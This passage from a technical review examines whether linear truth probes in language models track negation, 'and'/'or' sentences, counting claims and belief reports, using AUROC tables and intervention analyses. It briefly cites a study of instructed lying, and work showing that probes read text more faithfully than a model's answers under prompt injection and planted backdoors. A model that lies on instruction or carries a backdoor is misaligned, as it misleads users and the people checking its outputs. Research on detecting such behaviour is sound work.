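| at least one part is true | 59% | 100% | 100% |

On an equal mixture of "and" and "or" sentences, the additive probe can't exceed 79% accuracy, and its AUROC falls to about 0.9. This accuracy limit applies to every rule that uses the truth of the parts but not the connective, including rules that give one part more weight. Accuracy above 79% on this mixture, with a single cut-off, would therefore show that the connective affects the score, which separate AUROCs for "and" and "or" can't show.

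### Transfer to compound sentences

Bürger and colleagues trained a single truth direction on more and more types of statement about cities and measured how well it separated true from false statements of other types. A direction trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, as expected. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed that and also helped separate true from false "and" and "or" sentences, although these contain no "not". Adding compound sentences too helped only marginally more.

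Bürger and colleagues don't explain why negated training data help with "and" and "or". One plausible cause is that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes t_G with t_P. In the same model, the true and false number comparisons discussed earlier separated along t_G but not along t_P. If compound sentences behave similarly, t_P adds mostly noise to their scores, and balanced training data remove that noise.

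After Bürger and colleagues removed everything along t_G and t_P, a direction learned from city statements did not transfer to other topics. But when they added "and" sentences about cities to the training data, the new direction did separate true from false "and" and "or" sentences on other topics. Compound sentences on different topics therefore share a truth-related signal that simple statements lack. Bürger and colleagues consider this signal minor because it adds little to classification and no third principal component stands out.

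Even a minor signal could reveal how the model handles the parts of a sentence. The activation at the full stop might hold the truth of the first half along a separate direction. Simple statements have no first half, so a probe trained on them would miss that direction. The truth of the first half would also correlate positively with the truth of the whole sentence under both connectives, which would explain why training on "and" helped with "or". But a signal for the truth of the whole sentence would transfer in the same way, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

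Bao and colleagues trained their four kinds of probe on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on "and" and "or" versions of the affirmative ones. All four probes succeeded on both kinds of sentence in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. As with negation, transfer was better in more capable models. But success again means an AUROC above 0.5, and a probe that uses only one part of an "and" sentence can reach 0.79. The training data also contained every fact in the test sentences, so a probe that had learned the labels of individual facts could have reused them if the activation at the full stop retained some trace of each part.

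The probes did notably better on "and" than on "or" for statements about animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret. They had replaced "it" with the full subject in the "or" sentences to match the "and" sentences, so the pronoun does not explain the difference.

How the sentences were sampled explains only a little of the gap. False "and" sentences sometimes have two false parts, which makes them easier to tell from true ones, whereas true and false shared-subject "or" sentences always differ by one true part. If an additive probe's scores scatter around the number of true parts with a standard deviation of 0.5, its AUROC is 0.93 on "and" and 0.92 on these "or" sentences. A noticeable difference must have another cause, such as how the model processes "or".

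Marks and Tegmark also tested whether probes trained on simple statements work on their compound sentences, but they mostly discuss averages over all their test sets, which could hide weak results on "and" or "or". Their plots for LLaMA-2-13B show that true and false "and" sentences separate at later layers than simple statements do. This could be because the model first judges the parts and then combines them, but it could equally be because the model only needs more layers to carry information about the first part to the end of the sentence.

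Poulis and colleagues' results on "and" sentences rule out the one-part explanation, at least in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained and tested on two-city "and" sentences were almost perfect from the early to middle layers onwards, and probes trained on simple city statements transferred well to these sentences at layer 25. A probe trained on sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three sets of city statements, so it must have scored at least about 0.87 on the "and" sentences, compared with 0.79 for a probe that uses one part. Because it was trained on arithmetic, it can't have memorised facts about cities, but it could still be adding up the two parts of each sentence. Poulis and colleagues did not test "or".

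### The models' own verdicts

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, a study of instructed lying, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) also measured how well models themselves judge these sentences. They asked seven models to answer only "True" or "False" to statements with the topics and sentence types from Bürger and colleagues. The table shows accuracy with a neutral instruction, before any request to lie.

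| Model | Affirmative | "and" | "or" | Average of "and" and "or" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97% | 93% | 53% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 98% | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 96% | 78% | 63% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 98% | 94% | 81% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97% | 94% | 51% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 94% | 90% | 55% | 73% |

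Three models average above 79%, so their answers must depend on the connective. That dependence could be just a general lean towards "True" after "or", so these averages don't show that the models apply the rule for "or" correctly.

Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models do well on "and" but score close to 50% on "or". A model that called a sentence true only when both halves were true, whatever the connective, would produce almost exactly this pattern. It would get every "and" sentence right and about 51% of the "or" sentences, because in five of the six topics the two halves share a subject and are never both true. But a model that answered "True" to every "or" sentence would also score 50%, and Long and colleagues don't report whether the errors were wrong "True" answers or wrong "False" answers.

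The result for Llama-3.1-8B makes Bao and colleagues' success on "or" harder to interpret. Their probes separated true from false "or" sentences in the base model, but the instruction-tuned version answers "or" questions barely better than chance. Perhaps the model represents the truth of "or" sentences but fails to express it, as some base models do with negated statements. Or perhaps the probes add up the truth signals from each part, which would work on "or" sentences even if the model did not represent the meaning of "or".

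### Testing both connectives with one cut-off

Long and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on fourteen other sets. Twelve were the "and" and "or" versions of the six topics, and two contained miscellaneous claims. They read the activation at the last token before the model's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on these sets peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on the simple statements.

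The paper's table of accuracies by layer doesn't name its test sets, but it has the same peak, so it probably belongs to this experiment. At layer 16, with the neutral instruction, TTPD (the classifier built around t_G) is 85.6% accurate and logistic regression is 74.9% accurate. If all fourteen sets count equally, TTPD must have been right on at least 83% of the compound sentences, even if it made no mistakes on the miscellaneous claims. The corresponding minimum for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, at layer 21, is 82%.

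Both figures are above the 79% ceiling for rules that ignore the connective. This is the best evidence in these studies that a probe's score reflects more than the truth of the parts, but it depends on several assumptions. The sets might not count equally, and if Long and colleagues standardised each set's activations separately, each connective would in effect have had its own cut-off and the ceiling would not apply. Logistic regression stayed below the ceiling, so even if the assumptions hold, its score may reflect only the truth of the parts.

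The score could also depend on the connective without the model computing whether the whole sentence is true. Suppose "or" shifts every activation a fixed distance along the probe's direction, whatever the two parts are. With a shift of 1, an additive probe with a cut-off of 1.5 would classify all "and" and "or" sentences correctly. The last three columns compare this probe's scores with those of the plain additive probe and of a probe that tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

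| True parts | Connective | Whole sentence | Sum | Sum with a shift for "or" | Truth of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | and | true | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | or | true | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | and | false | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | or | true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | and | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | or | false | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing scores for the same pairs of statements in both templates would easily distinguish the three probes. The plain additive probe would give each pair the same score under "and" and "or". The shifted probe would score "or" higher for every pair, including pairs of two false statements. Only a probe that tracks the whole sentence would score "or" higher when exactly one statement is true and score both templates the same otherwise.

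None of the five studies appears to have made this comparison or reported a probe's score from one part alone. Most of the "or" sentences from Bürger and colleagues are poorly suited to it because their halves exclude each other. If the same pairs were joined by "and", the result would always be false, and no sentence would have two true halves. Unrelated statements, as in the "or" sentences from Marks and Tegmark, would allow all four combinations of true and false halves.

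### Counting over longer lists

"Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" means the same as an "and" sentence, since it is true if both cities are in France. With more cities on the list, this no longer holds. Poulis and colleagues used examples such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which is true. Replacing Beijing with Berlin would make it false, even though the list would then have one more German city. A score that only rises with the number of German cities therefore can't rank such sentences correctly.

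In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple city statements transferred well to two-city lists but much worse to five-city lists and to claims about two countries at once. Training on a counting task didn't solve the problem, since a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, close to chance. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82 on them, so the activations do contain an imperfect signal for whether the count is right. That signal lies along a different direction from the one that works for two cities. Even when probes were trained and tested on lists of the same length, performance began to decline at three cities.

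The additive account predicts a break at this point, because an extra true part can make the sentence false only in lists of three or more. Poulis and colleagues argue instead that truth directions break down when the model has to compute and store intermediate results, such as a running count. Their arithmetic tasks support this. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and probes trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. The additive account can't explain that decline, because "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" has no parts that are true or false. Sentence length might also matter, because the harder tasks have longer sentences.

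Changing the wording slightly would help separate the two explanations for the lists of cities. "At least 2 of the following cities are in Germany" requires the model to check and count the same five cities, but adding a German city never makes it false. If probes trained on simple statements worked on "at least 2" and failed on "exactly 2", difficulty with counting could not be the main reason for the failure, and the additive account would be the better explanation.

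## Does a model build the truth of the whole from the truth of its parts?

*Propositional compositionality in neural language models* (Li, Patil and Rawlins, 2026) provides some direct evidence that models build the truth of "and" sentences from the truth of their parts, but its abstract contains no figures to show how strong that evidence is. Most other relevant work tests abilities a model would need to do this, such as keeping track of which property belongs to which person.

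Composition here means that the model represents whether each part of a sentence is true and then computes from those values whether the whole is true. A probe's success on "and" and "or" sentences doesn't establish this, because the probe itself may be combining the parts' truth values by adding them up.

Negation is the simplest case because it has only one part. On one reading, t_P represents the truth of the core proposition. If so, a model judging "The salmon is not a fish" combines the truth value of "The salmon is a fish" with the "not". For "and" and "or", it has to keep two truth values and combine them by the right rule.

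### Right answers without a middle step

A model can correctly answer a question that seems to need two steps without taking the first one. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied tasks such as naming the year a film's director was born. The answer is *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is the film, *f* gives its director and *g* gives a person's year of birth. They call a model's processing compositional if it computes *f*(*x*) on the way to the answer, and direct if it reaches the answer with no detectable trace of *f*(*x*).

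Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the middle step by applying the logit lens to each layer of Llama 3 (3B) and recording how highly the word for *f*(*x*) ranked among the layer's predicted words. One task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, so that "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In this task, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. In the film task, the director's name did not show up at any layer, even though they examined only questions that the model answered correctly.

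In most examples, the middle step's score was either clearly high or clearly low. The score was the highest value of 1/rank that the middle step reached in any layer, and for 82% of examples it was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Across tasks, the score was only weakly related to accuracy (*r*² = 0.22). It had a much stronger inverse relation (*r*² = 0.65) to how close adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding comes to the answer's vector at the output. When the result is close, the model tends to skip the middle step.

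This direct route is less plausible for compound statements. The 1,496 city statements that Bürger and colleagues used can form more than two million ordered pairs, and hardly any of those pairs will have appeared in a model's training text. A model that judges arbitrary pairs correctly must therefore combine information from both halves, but that information need not be about truth. Checking whether each city is associated with its stated country gives the right answer for nearly every "and" sentence in the data.

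Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured how often models fail to combine two steps that they get right separately. Over four tasks, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed in 72% of such cases, and the largest, with 405 billion, failed in 39%. The instruction-tuned 405B model did no better than the 70B model. Reasoning models, which can write down the middle step, did better. o4-mini failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. A model may likewise classify "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is not in Italy" correctly and still misclassify a sentence that joins them.

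### What would show composition

Four findings together would make a good case that a model composes truth values:

1. A probe can decode the truth of each part separately from the truth of the whole.
2. The model keeps each value tied to the right clause.
3. Changing the value of one part changes the model's verdict on the whole in the way the connective demands.
4. The same procedure works on combinations that the model has not met before.

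Only the third directly tests whether the model uses the truth values. The others matter because an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, for example by changing which country the model takes the sentence to mention. The first two can also hold without the third, since a model might represent both truth values at the end of a sentence but base its answer on something else.

### Reading the truth of one clause

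A probe's results depend heavily on where in the sentence it reads. In "It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Dortmund is in Italy," the vector at "France" can't contain anything about Dortmund, which comes later. A probe there can therefore read the truth of the first claim about as easily as the truth of a simple statement, and the result doesn't depend on the truth of the whole. The vector at the final full stop could hold the truth of the first claim, the second claim, the whole, or some mixture.

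A probe trained at the full stop to detect whether the first claim is true can score well by detecting whether the whole sentence is true, because the two are correlated. The next table gives the AUROC that three kinds of signal would produce for the truth of the first claim, calculated for the "and" sentences of Marks and Tegmark, in which each claim is true with probability 0.71.

| What the signal tracks | All "and" sentences | False "and" sentences only | Sentences with exactly one true claim |
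| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth of the whole | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of true claims | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Truth of the first claim | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column tests for a separate signal by comparing sentences like "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Italy" with sentences like "Paris is in Italy and Dortmund is in Germany". Both are false and contain one true claim, so a probe that tells them apart must have information about which claim is true. An AUROC of 0.9 over all the sentences would not be evidence for a separate signal.

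Li, Patil and Rawlins propose the linear compositionality hypothesis, that models can use representations of propositions compositionally, and support it with evidence from logical connectives. Their first result, which matches the first criterion, is that the truth values of individual conjuncts, the claims that "and" joins, can be decoded independently of the truth value of the conjunction. But the abstract doesn't give the models, the datasets, the probes' accuracy or the token they read. Depending on the token and the comparison sentences, the result could be strong, as in the last column, or could show little more than that a truth probe works on the first half of a sentence.

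### Switching one clause from false to true

Li and colleagues' second result is causal. They report that intervening on individual conjuncts can affect the truth value of the whole. How much this establishes depends on what effect we should expect such an intervention to have.

If *a* and *b* are the truth values of claims A and B, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then "A and B" has the value *ab* and "A or B" has the value *a* + *b* − *ab*. Switching *a* from 0 to 1 raises the value of "A and B" by *b* and that of "A or B" by 1 − *b*. So switching A from false to true should affect "A and B" only when B is true, and "A or B" only when B is false.

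| Sentence | B | Whole before the switch | Whole after the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | true | false | true |
| A and B | false | false | false |
| A or B | true | true | true |
| A or B | false | false | true |

The second and third rows, where nothing should change, are as important as the other two. Suppose an experimenter adds a truth direction to the activation at the end of the first claim. Attention may carry some of that direction to the final token, where it pushes the model towards "True" without any logic. This leakage would shift the model towards "True" by the same amount in all four rows, so an experimenter who reported only the first row would count it as a success.

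According to the abstract, the intervention "affects" the truth value of the whole, which is compatible with either pattern. The abstract describes interventions only on conjuncts, so it gives no evidence about whether the effect's dependence on B reverses when "or" replaces "and".

Even the full pattern has a simple explanation, though it counts as composition. A model's log-odds of answering "True" could be 4 times the number of true claims, minus 6 after "and" or minus 2 after "or", with a positive result meaning "True".

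| Sentence | B | Log-odds before the switch | Log-odds after the switch | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | true | −2 | 2 | changes to "True" |
| A and B | false | −6 | −2 | stays "False" |
| A or B | true | 2 | 6 | stays "True" |
| A or B | false | −2 | 2 | changes to "True" |

All four verdicts are right, although the switch adds exactly 4 every time. This model adds up the evidence and uses a lower threshold after "or". It composes in the sense defined above because it computes the verdict from the truth of the parts. However, it has no separate representation of whether the whole sentence is true before it applies the threshold. A probe trained on its activations would find a count of true claims and a marker for the connective.

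The example also shows that two claims can appear to interact when an experimenter measures probability but not when they measure log-odds. In the "and" rows, making A true raises the probability of "True" from 12% to 88% when B is true, but only from 0.2% to 12% when B is false. The log-odds rise by the same amount in both cases.

The sentence "Exactly one of these claims is true" can test whether a model does more than add up the evidence for each claim. When claim A changes from false to true, the sentence should become false if claim B is true, and true if B is false. Adding evidence can't give both results, whatever the threshold, because more evidence for A always shifts the log-odds in the same direction. If the verdict changed correctly in both cases, the model would have to be combining the two values by something more than a sum. Probes have done poorly on "exactly 2 of the following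 cities", which suggests this would be a hard test, though counting over a list of five may be hard for other reasons.

In tests by Long and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did well on "and" but close to chance on "or". The model might be requiring both parts to be true in either case. If so, switching A from false to true in "A or B" would change the verdict only when B was true, which an intervention could check.

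### Which part of the activation to change

The kind of intervention also limits what the result means. If an experimenter copies the whole activation at the end of "Paris is in France" into a sentence with "Paris is in Italy", the copy includes the country as well as the truth value. Later layers could then work out the truth value from "France" instead of using the copied one. To show that the model uses a truth value, the copied part must carry only that value. A good check is to copy it from an unrelated true claim, such as one about a chemical symbol. If only the truth value matters to the final step, the swap should work just as well.

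The logic behind such swaps comes from work on natural language inference. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) sets out a test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The experimenter takes the representation that supposedly holds an intermediate value, moves it from one input to another, and makes the same change to the intermediate value in the algorithm. The network passes if its output then matches the algorithm's. The researchers concluded that, for some examples, the network computed the relation between two noun phrases and used it in its prediction.

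Doan and colleagues used a method derived from this one for their two signals, event match and polarity agreement. They note that finding the two signals separately does not show that a model combines them, so they also changed both at once. Likewise, decoding the conjuncts A and B separately, or even intervening on each in turn, does not show whether the model ever combines them.

Another of their experiments shows that a signal can pass the standard tests and still not behave like a value that can be moved between prompts. They started from prompts in which a given sentence and the claim described the same event, then copied in the polarity-agreement signal from another prompt.

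| Prompt the signal came from | Copied value | Answer should | Phi-4 Mini Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events match | same | stay | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Events match | opposite | reverse | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Events don't match | same | stay | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Events don't match | opposite | reverse | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The percentages are how often the answer did what it should, measured at the end of the claim. In the third row, the copied value was the same as the original, so the answer should have stayed the same, but it usually changed. At the token where the model answers, the figures in that row were even lower, at 1.6% and 0.1%. The success in the last row therefore means little, because the answer changed whichever value the signal was supposed to carry.

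Doan and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may form the agreement signal only when the events match, or it may represent the signal differently when they don't. When no event matches, the answer is "unknown" whatever the polarities are, so the model doesn't need the signal.

Some compound sentences also have a part that can't affect the verdict. The second claim makes no difference when it follows a true claim and "or", or a false claim and "and". If a probe failed to find the second claim's truth in those sentences, that would not be evidence against the model combining the truth of the parts in the others. Training a probe or a swap on all four combinations together may average over cases where the model computes the second claim's truth and cases where it doesn't.

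### Keeping each value with its clause

"And" and "or" treat their two claims alike, so a model can evaluate the whole sentence without representing which claim is true. It does need to represent this when the claims play different roles, as when only one is negated. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is not in Italy" is true, while "Paris is in Italy and Dortmund is not in Germany" is false. Without the "not", each sentence contains one true claim and one false one. A model that represented only how many claims were true, and that one of them was negated, couldn't distinguish the two sentences.

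Cognitive scientists call this general difficulty the binding problem. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) describes it as a long-standing question about how networks represent relationships between features. Some models handle it well for negation in simple settings. Doan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct a claim and three sentences, only one of which described the same event as the claim, then added or removed a "not" in one of the sentences. In Qwen3-8B, changing the relevant sentence shifted the preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as changing one of the others. In Phi-4 Mini, it shifted the preference 15 times as much. So the models attached each "not" to the right event, at least well enough to largely ignore the irrelevant ones.

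Work on properties of people shows most clearly how a network might do this. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read propositions out of a model's activations. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", their method should return that Alice lives in Laos and Bob in Peru, not the other way round. They used Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and short texts that gave each of two people a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

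The method has two stages. First, a separate probe for each category (names, countries, occupations and foods) checks each token for a value in that category. Each value has a direction, equal to its mean activation minus the average over all values. The probe chooses the value whose direction has the highest dot product with the token's activation, or none if every dot product falls below a threshold. This identifies "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru", but not who lives where.

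The second stage uses Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that an activation can contain a binding component as well as one for the word itself. Tokens that belong together, such as "Alice" and "Laos", have similar binding components. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt located the part of the activation space that holds these components and checked by intervention that the model uses it to link names and properties. For each country, occupation and food, the method then picks the name with the most similar binding component.

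They trained the probes only on template sentences, then tested them on the same information rewritten as short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored each method by the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions shared by the method's output and the answer key, divided by the number that appear in either. Binding errors lower this score sharply. If a method gets all six facts right except that it swaps the two countries, four propositions match and eight appear in total, so the score is 0.5. On the stories and translations, the probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model directly. In tests with prompt injections, planted backdoors and gender bias, the probes' propositions were more faithful to the text than the model's own answers.

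The experiment shows that models can hold several bound facts at once and that a linear method can recover them. It provides less evidence about truth, because the propositions describe what the text asserts and no step tests whether those assertions are correct. The binding components are part of the model, but the probing method does the lookup that joins a name to a country. For a compound statement, the corresponding claim would be that the model binds "false" to the clause about Dortmund and that a later step retrieves that value when the sentence requires it.

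Feng and colleagues' approach suggests how to test whether a model uses binding components to keep the truth values of two clauses apart. A model could instead leave each value at the end of its own clause, where attention could fetch it later. Interventions could distinguish these two arrangements. If the model relies on position, changing the activation at the end of the first clause should be enough to change the truth value it uses for that clause. If the final token holds both values with binding components, swapping those components should exchange the values. That exchange would leave the model's verdict on "A and B" unchanged but alter its verdict on "A and not B" whenever A and B have different truth values.

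There is also evidence that edits have to follow a sentence's grammar, not just its word order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments that edited a network's internal representations to make sentences passive or change their tense. The edits had high accuracy when they followed sentence structure and low accuracy when they followed only linear order. An intervention on "the first clause" may therefore need to target a grammatical role, since a "not" or an "or" may not apply to the first claim in the sentence.

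### Combinations that training left out

Someone who has learned what "not" and "or" mean can understand their combination without having seen it before. It is hard to test whether a large language model can do the same, because nobody can ensure that a combination was absent from its training text. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) avoided this problem in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* by training small networks from scratch on formulas.

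Each network received a formula and had to produce truth values that make it true, such as *a* = 1 and *e* = 1 for *a* XOR (NOT *e*). The formulas had up to five variables and used the operators NOT, AND, OR, XOR and "if and only if". The main model was a transformer with about 1.8 million parameters. For comparison, the team replaced the part that reads the formula with a graph network, whose connections follow the formula's structure, or with an LSTM, which processes one symbol after another.

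Every network solved at least 87% of ordinary test formulas, but this is less impressive given that, on average, half of all complete assignments satisfy a formula in the validation data. A network can also score highly by using shortcuts. In the original data, which came from earlier work, the formulas had most of their structure on one side, and networks trained on them lost at least 25% in accuracy on mirror-image formulas. Every two-sided operator in the data means the same in either order, so a network that had learned the operators' rules should have done equally well on both. Langedijk and colleagues rebalanced the data before continuing.

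They then rewrote the training formulas so that certain patterns never occurred. Some networks were trained without XOR applied to NOT, for instance, and others without NOT applied to OR. In most cases the networks handled the missing pattern, so what they had learned about the operators was at least partly general. But when the missing pattern was NOT applied to another operator, the standard transformers failed on even the simplest formulas that contained it. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that these transformers have to learn a specialised negation for every operator. Building structure into the network, for example by encoding each symbol's place in the formula's tree, helped in two of three cases, but performance still lagged well behind.

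This is only indirect evidence about composition in language models, because the networks were tiny and never saw ordinary language. They were also given the truth of the whole and had to find values for the parts, which requires a search that judging a sentence does not. But a transformer can evidently do well on logical formulas without having one "not" that works everywhere, so a language model that judges familiar types of sentences correctly may not have learned a general rule either.

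With a pretrained model, experimenters can instead test whether an internal signal found in one kind of sentence still works in another. Doan and colleagues found a polarity-agreement signal in template sentences, then tested it on 620 examples from MNLI, a large collection of natural inference problems. Copying in the signal's opposite value at the answer token reversed the model's preference between "true" and "false" in 91% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Phi-4 Mini. Phi-4 Mini labelled only 55% of these examples correctly, so the signal carried over to natural sentences better than the model's accuracy did. To test a signal for the truth of conjuncts in the same way, experimenters would find it in pairs of city statements, then switch it in sentences that join a claim about a city to one about an animal.

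## What happens when one clause sits inside another?

Nobody seems to have tested a truth probe on sentences such as "Anna believes that the city of Paris is in Australia", or on double negations and conditionals. In these sentences, the truth of the inner clause can determine the truth of the whole sentence, restrict it or leave it open, depending on the surrounding words. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how models distinguish a character's beliefs from the facts, and from models' answers to questions about belief.

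### How the inner clause bears on the whole

A stands for a claim such as "the city of Paris is in France". The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a probe that detects only whether A is true, scored against labels for the whole sentence. These values hold if half the claims are true and Anna believes half of the true claims and half of the false ones.

| Sentence | Whole sentence if A is true | Whole sentence if A is false | AUROC of a probe that reads only A |
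| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is true that A | true | false | 1 |
| It is not the case that A | false | true | 0 |
| It is not false that A | true | false | 1 |
| Anna knows that A | depends on Anna | false | 0.83 |
| Anna believes that A | depends on Anna | depends on Anna | 0.5 |

The row for "knows" uses a simple definition from *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), in which a person knows something if she believes it and it is true. Philosophers usually require more, but truth is the part that matters here. A probe that detects only whether A is true would score well on "knows" while labeling every true claim as known, including those Anna has never heard of.

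A probe at the final token should track the truth of the whole sentence. For "Anna believes that A", it can't do so unless the context includes information about Anna, yet a probe that can only output "true" or "false" will still output one of them. The three-way classifier from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would suit such sentences better, because it can also output "neither". An experimenter could instead put a sentence about Anna's opinions before the test sentence. But Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that preceding sentences often shift the outputs of truth probes even when they shouldn't.

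Reported speech raises the same problem. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) uses the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The sentence's author vouches that the company said this, but not that it is phasing out the routers. The phase-out is true from the company's perspective and unknown from the author's.

Negating "knows" causes a further difficulty. Both "John knows that Bob ran" and "John doesn't know that Bob ran" presuppose, or take for granted, that Bob ran. *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives* (2025) handles presuppositions by splitting the meaning into two parts and negating only one. On that account, neither "Anna knows that Paris is in Australia" nor "Anna doesn't know that Paris is in Australia" is true, whereas the second is true on the simple definition of knowledge above. Adding "not" and flipping the label, as the standard datasets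 do, would therefore build one side of a dispute among linguists into the training data.

Existing truth-probing datasets don't include these cases. The set from Poulis and colleagues, for example, has plain statements, statements with "not", pairs joined by "and", counting claims and arithmetic, but no belief reports, conditionals or double negations. The only embedding in the usual data is the frame for compound statements, "It is the case both that … and that …", which doesn't change the truth of the clauses inside it, so a probe could ignore the frame and still do well.

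### Two negations in one sentence

"It is not the case that the city of Paris is not in France" is true because the two negations cancel. No probing or intervention study seems to cover such sentences, although they could help to settle what t_P represents. Two candidates are the truth of the core proposition and the XOR of the sentence's truth with whether it contains a negation. These have the same labels for sentences with a single "not", but different labels for doubly negated sentences like this one.

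The scores below use the earlier example, in which t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 1.5 and is perpendicular to it. They are for the true sentence above. The false sentence with "Australia" gets the same scores with the opposite sign, so a positive score means the probe ranks the pair correctly.

| What happens in the model | Position of the true sentence | Score from a probe trained on affirmative statements | Score along t_G |
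| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t_P carries the truth of the core proposition | t_G + t_P | 3.25 | 1 |
| t_P carries the XOR of truth and "contains a negation" | t_G − t_P | −1.25 | 1 |
| The model takes account of only one negation | −t_G + t_P | 1.25 | −1 |

In this example, the affirmative probe gives reversed answers on single negations but would classify double negations correctly in the first and third rows. In the third row, it would be right because the model had misread the sentence. An experimenter would need both scores to tell the rows apart, so a success by the affirmative probe alone would mean little.

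Doan and colleagues studied something close to double negation in their inference task, where a negated claim follows from an identical negated sentence. Qwen3-8B was almost always right in such cases, and Phi-4 Mini was right somewhat less often. But the negations are in separate sentences, so the model only has to detect that they match, whereas a double negation inside one sentence requires it to apply one "not" to the result of the other.

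### Negation without "not"

English also negates with words such as "never" and "no", with prefixes such as "un-", and with verbs such as "fail". Doan and colleagues have the best evidence on how models represent these forms internally. The polarity-agreement signal described earlier worked whatever the wording, but the signal for the polarity of the claim alone was less robust. Of the six forms tested, "failed to" had the lowest success rates. Swapping the claim's polarity signal at the end of the claim gave the required answer in 60% of cases in Phi-4 Mini and 67% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 88% and 92% for the best form. The way the models represent that a claim is negative seems to depend somewhat on the wording, while the result of comparing two polarities hardly depends on it.

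This suggests that a polarity direction fitted on sentences with "not", like the one TTPD uses to adjust its cut-off, might place "failed to" sentences less reliably. But the evidence comes from a different task, and from swapping a signal rather than reading it with a probe.

Negation through "no" is further from what these experiments cover. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, although the two sentences have different subjects. Doan and colleagues' rule requires an identical event, so it would return "unknown", which they name as a limit of their design. The earlier translation experiments with words like "unwilling" offer a hint about prefixes, but they did not involve truth.

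### Keeping a character's belief apart from the facts

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines the internals of models that read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then supply the color after "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Steele, Wen and Han varied the order of the first two sentences so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last color mentioned.

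Steele and colleagues swapped parts of the activation between prompts, much as Doan and colleagues did. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, they found two parts with different jobs:

- One holds the color. Changing it altered the answer about reality almost as strongly as the answer about Anna, with 89% to 95% of the effect carrying over, so it has no mark saying whose color it is.
- The other, which they call a router, sits where the question is asked. Changing it switched the answer between Anna's color and the real one, without importing any color from the other prompt.

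The routers for belief and for reality were nearly perpendicular, so they are not two ends of one axis. The models apparently store what Anna believes in the same form as a fact and separate the two when a question is about one of them.

If models treated remembered facts in the same way, the activation at the full stop of a belief report might contain the content of the clause with nothing to mark it as Anna's opinion, because no question has been asked by then. A probe reading that activation would then measure whether the claim about Paris is true, not whether Anna believes it. This is a conjecture, because the colors in the experiment came from the text, and Steele and colleagues measured which color the model named, not a truth direction. The held-out tests were also small, with 72 to 96 items each from a handful of templates.

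*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) extended the approach to paintings, dreams, the past, reported speech and hypotheticals such as "If things were different, the cup would be green". In three models with about 3 billion parameters, a router found with one kind of context also controlled the others, far better than random parts of the activation did. Belief did not stand out. A truth probe that confuses a clause under "believes" with a plain assertion might therefore make the same mistake with fiction and hypotheticals. Training the probe on belief reports alone might help with those too.

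For a belief about a belief ("Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is"), the model seems to use the same store for the color but a different router. Steele and colleagues treat this result as preliminary. In the same task, a 3B model picked the right color 94% of the time when the text mentioned one color and 28% of the time when it mentioned two. With one color, the model can answer correctly by copying it, so success on nested clauses is weak evidence that a model tracks the nesting unless the text also contains a competing answer.

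### Models' answers about knowledge and belief

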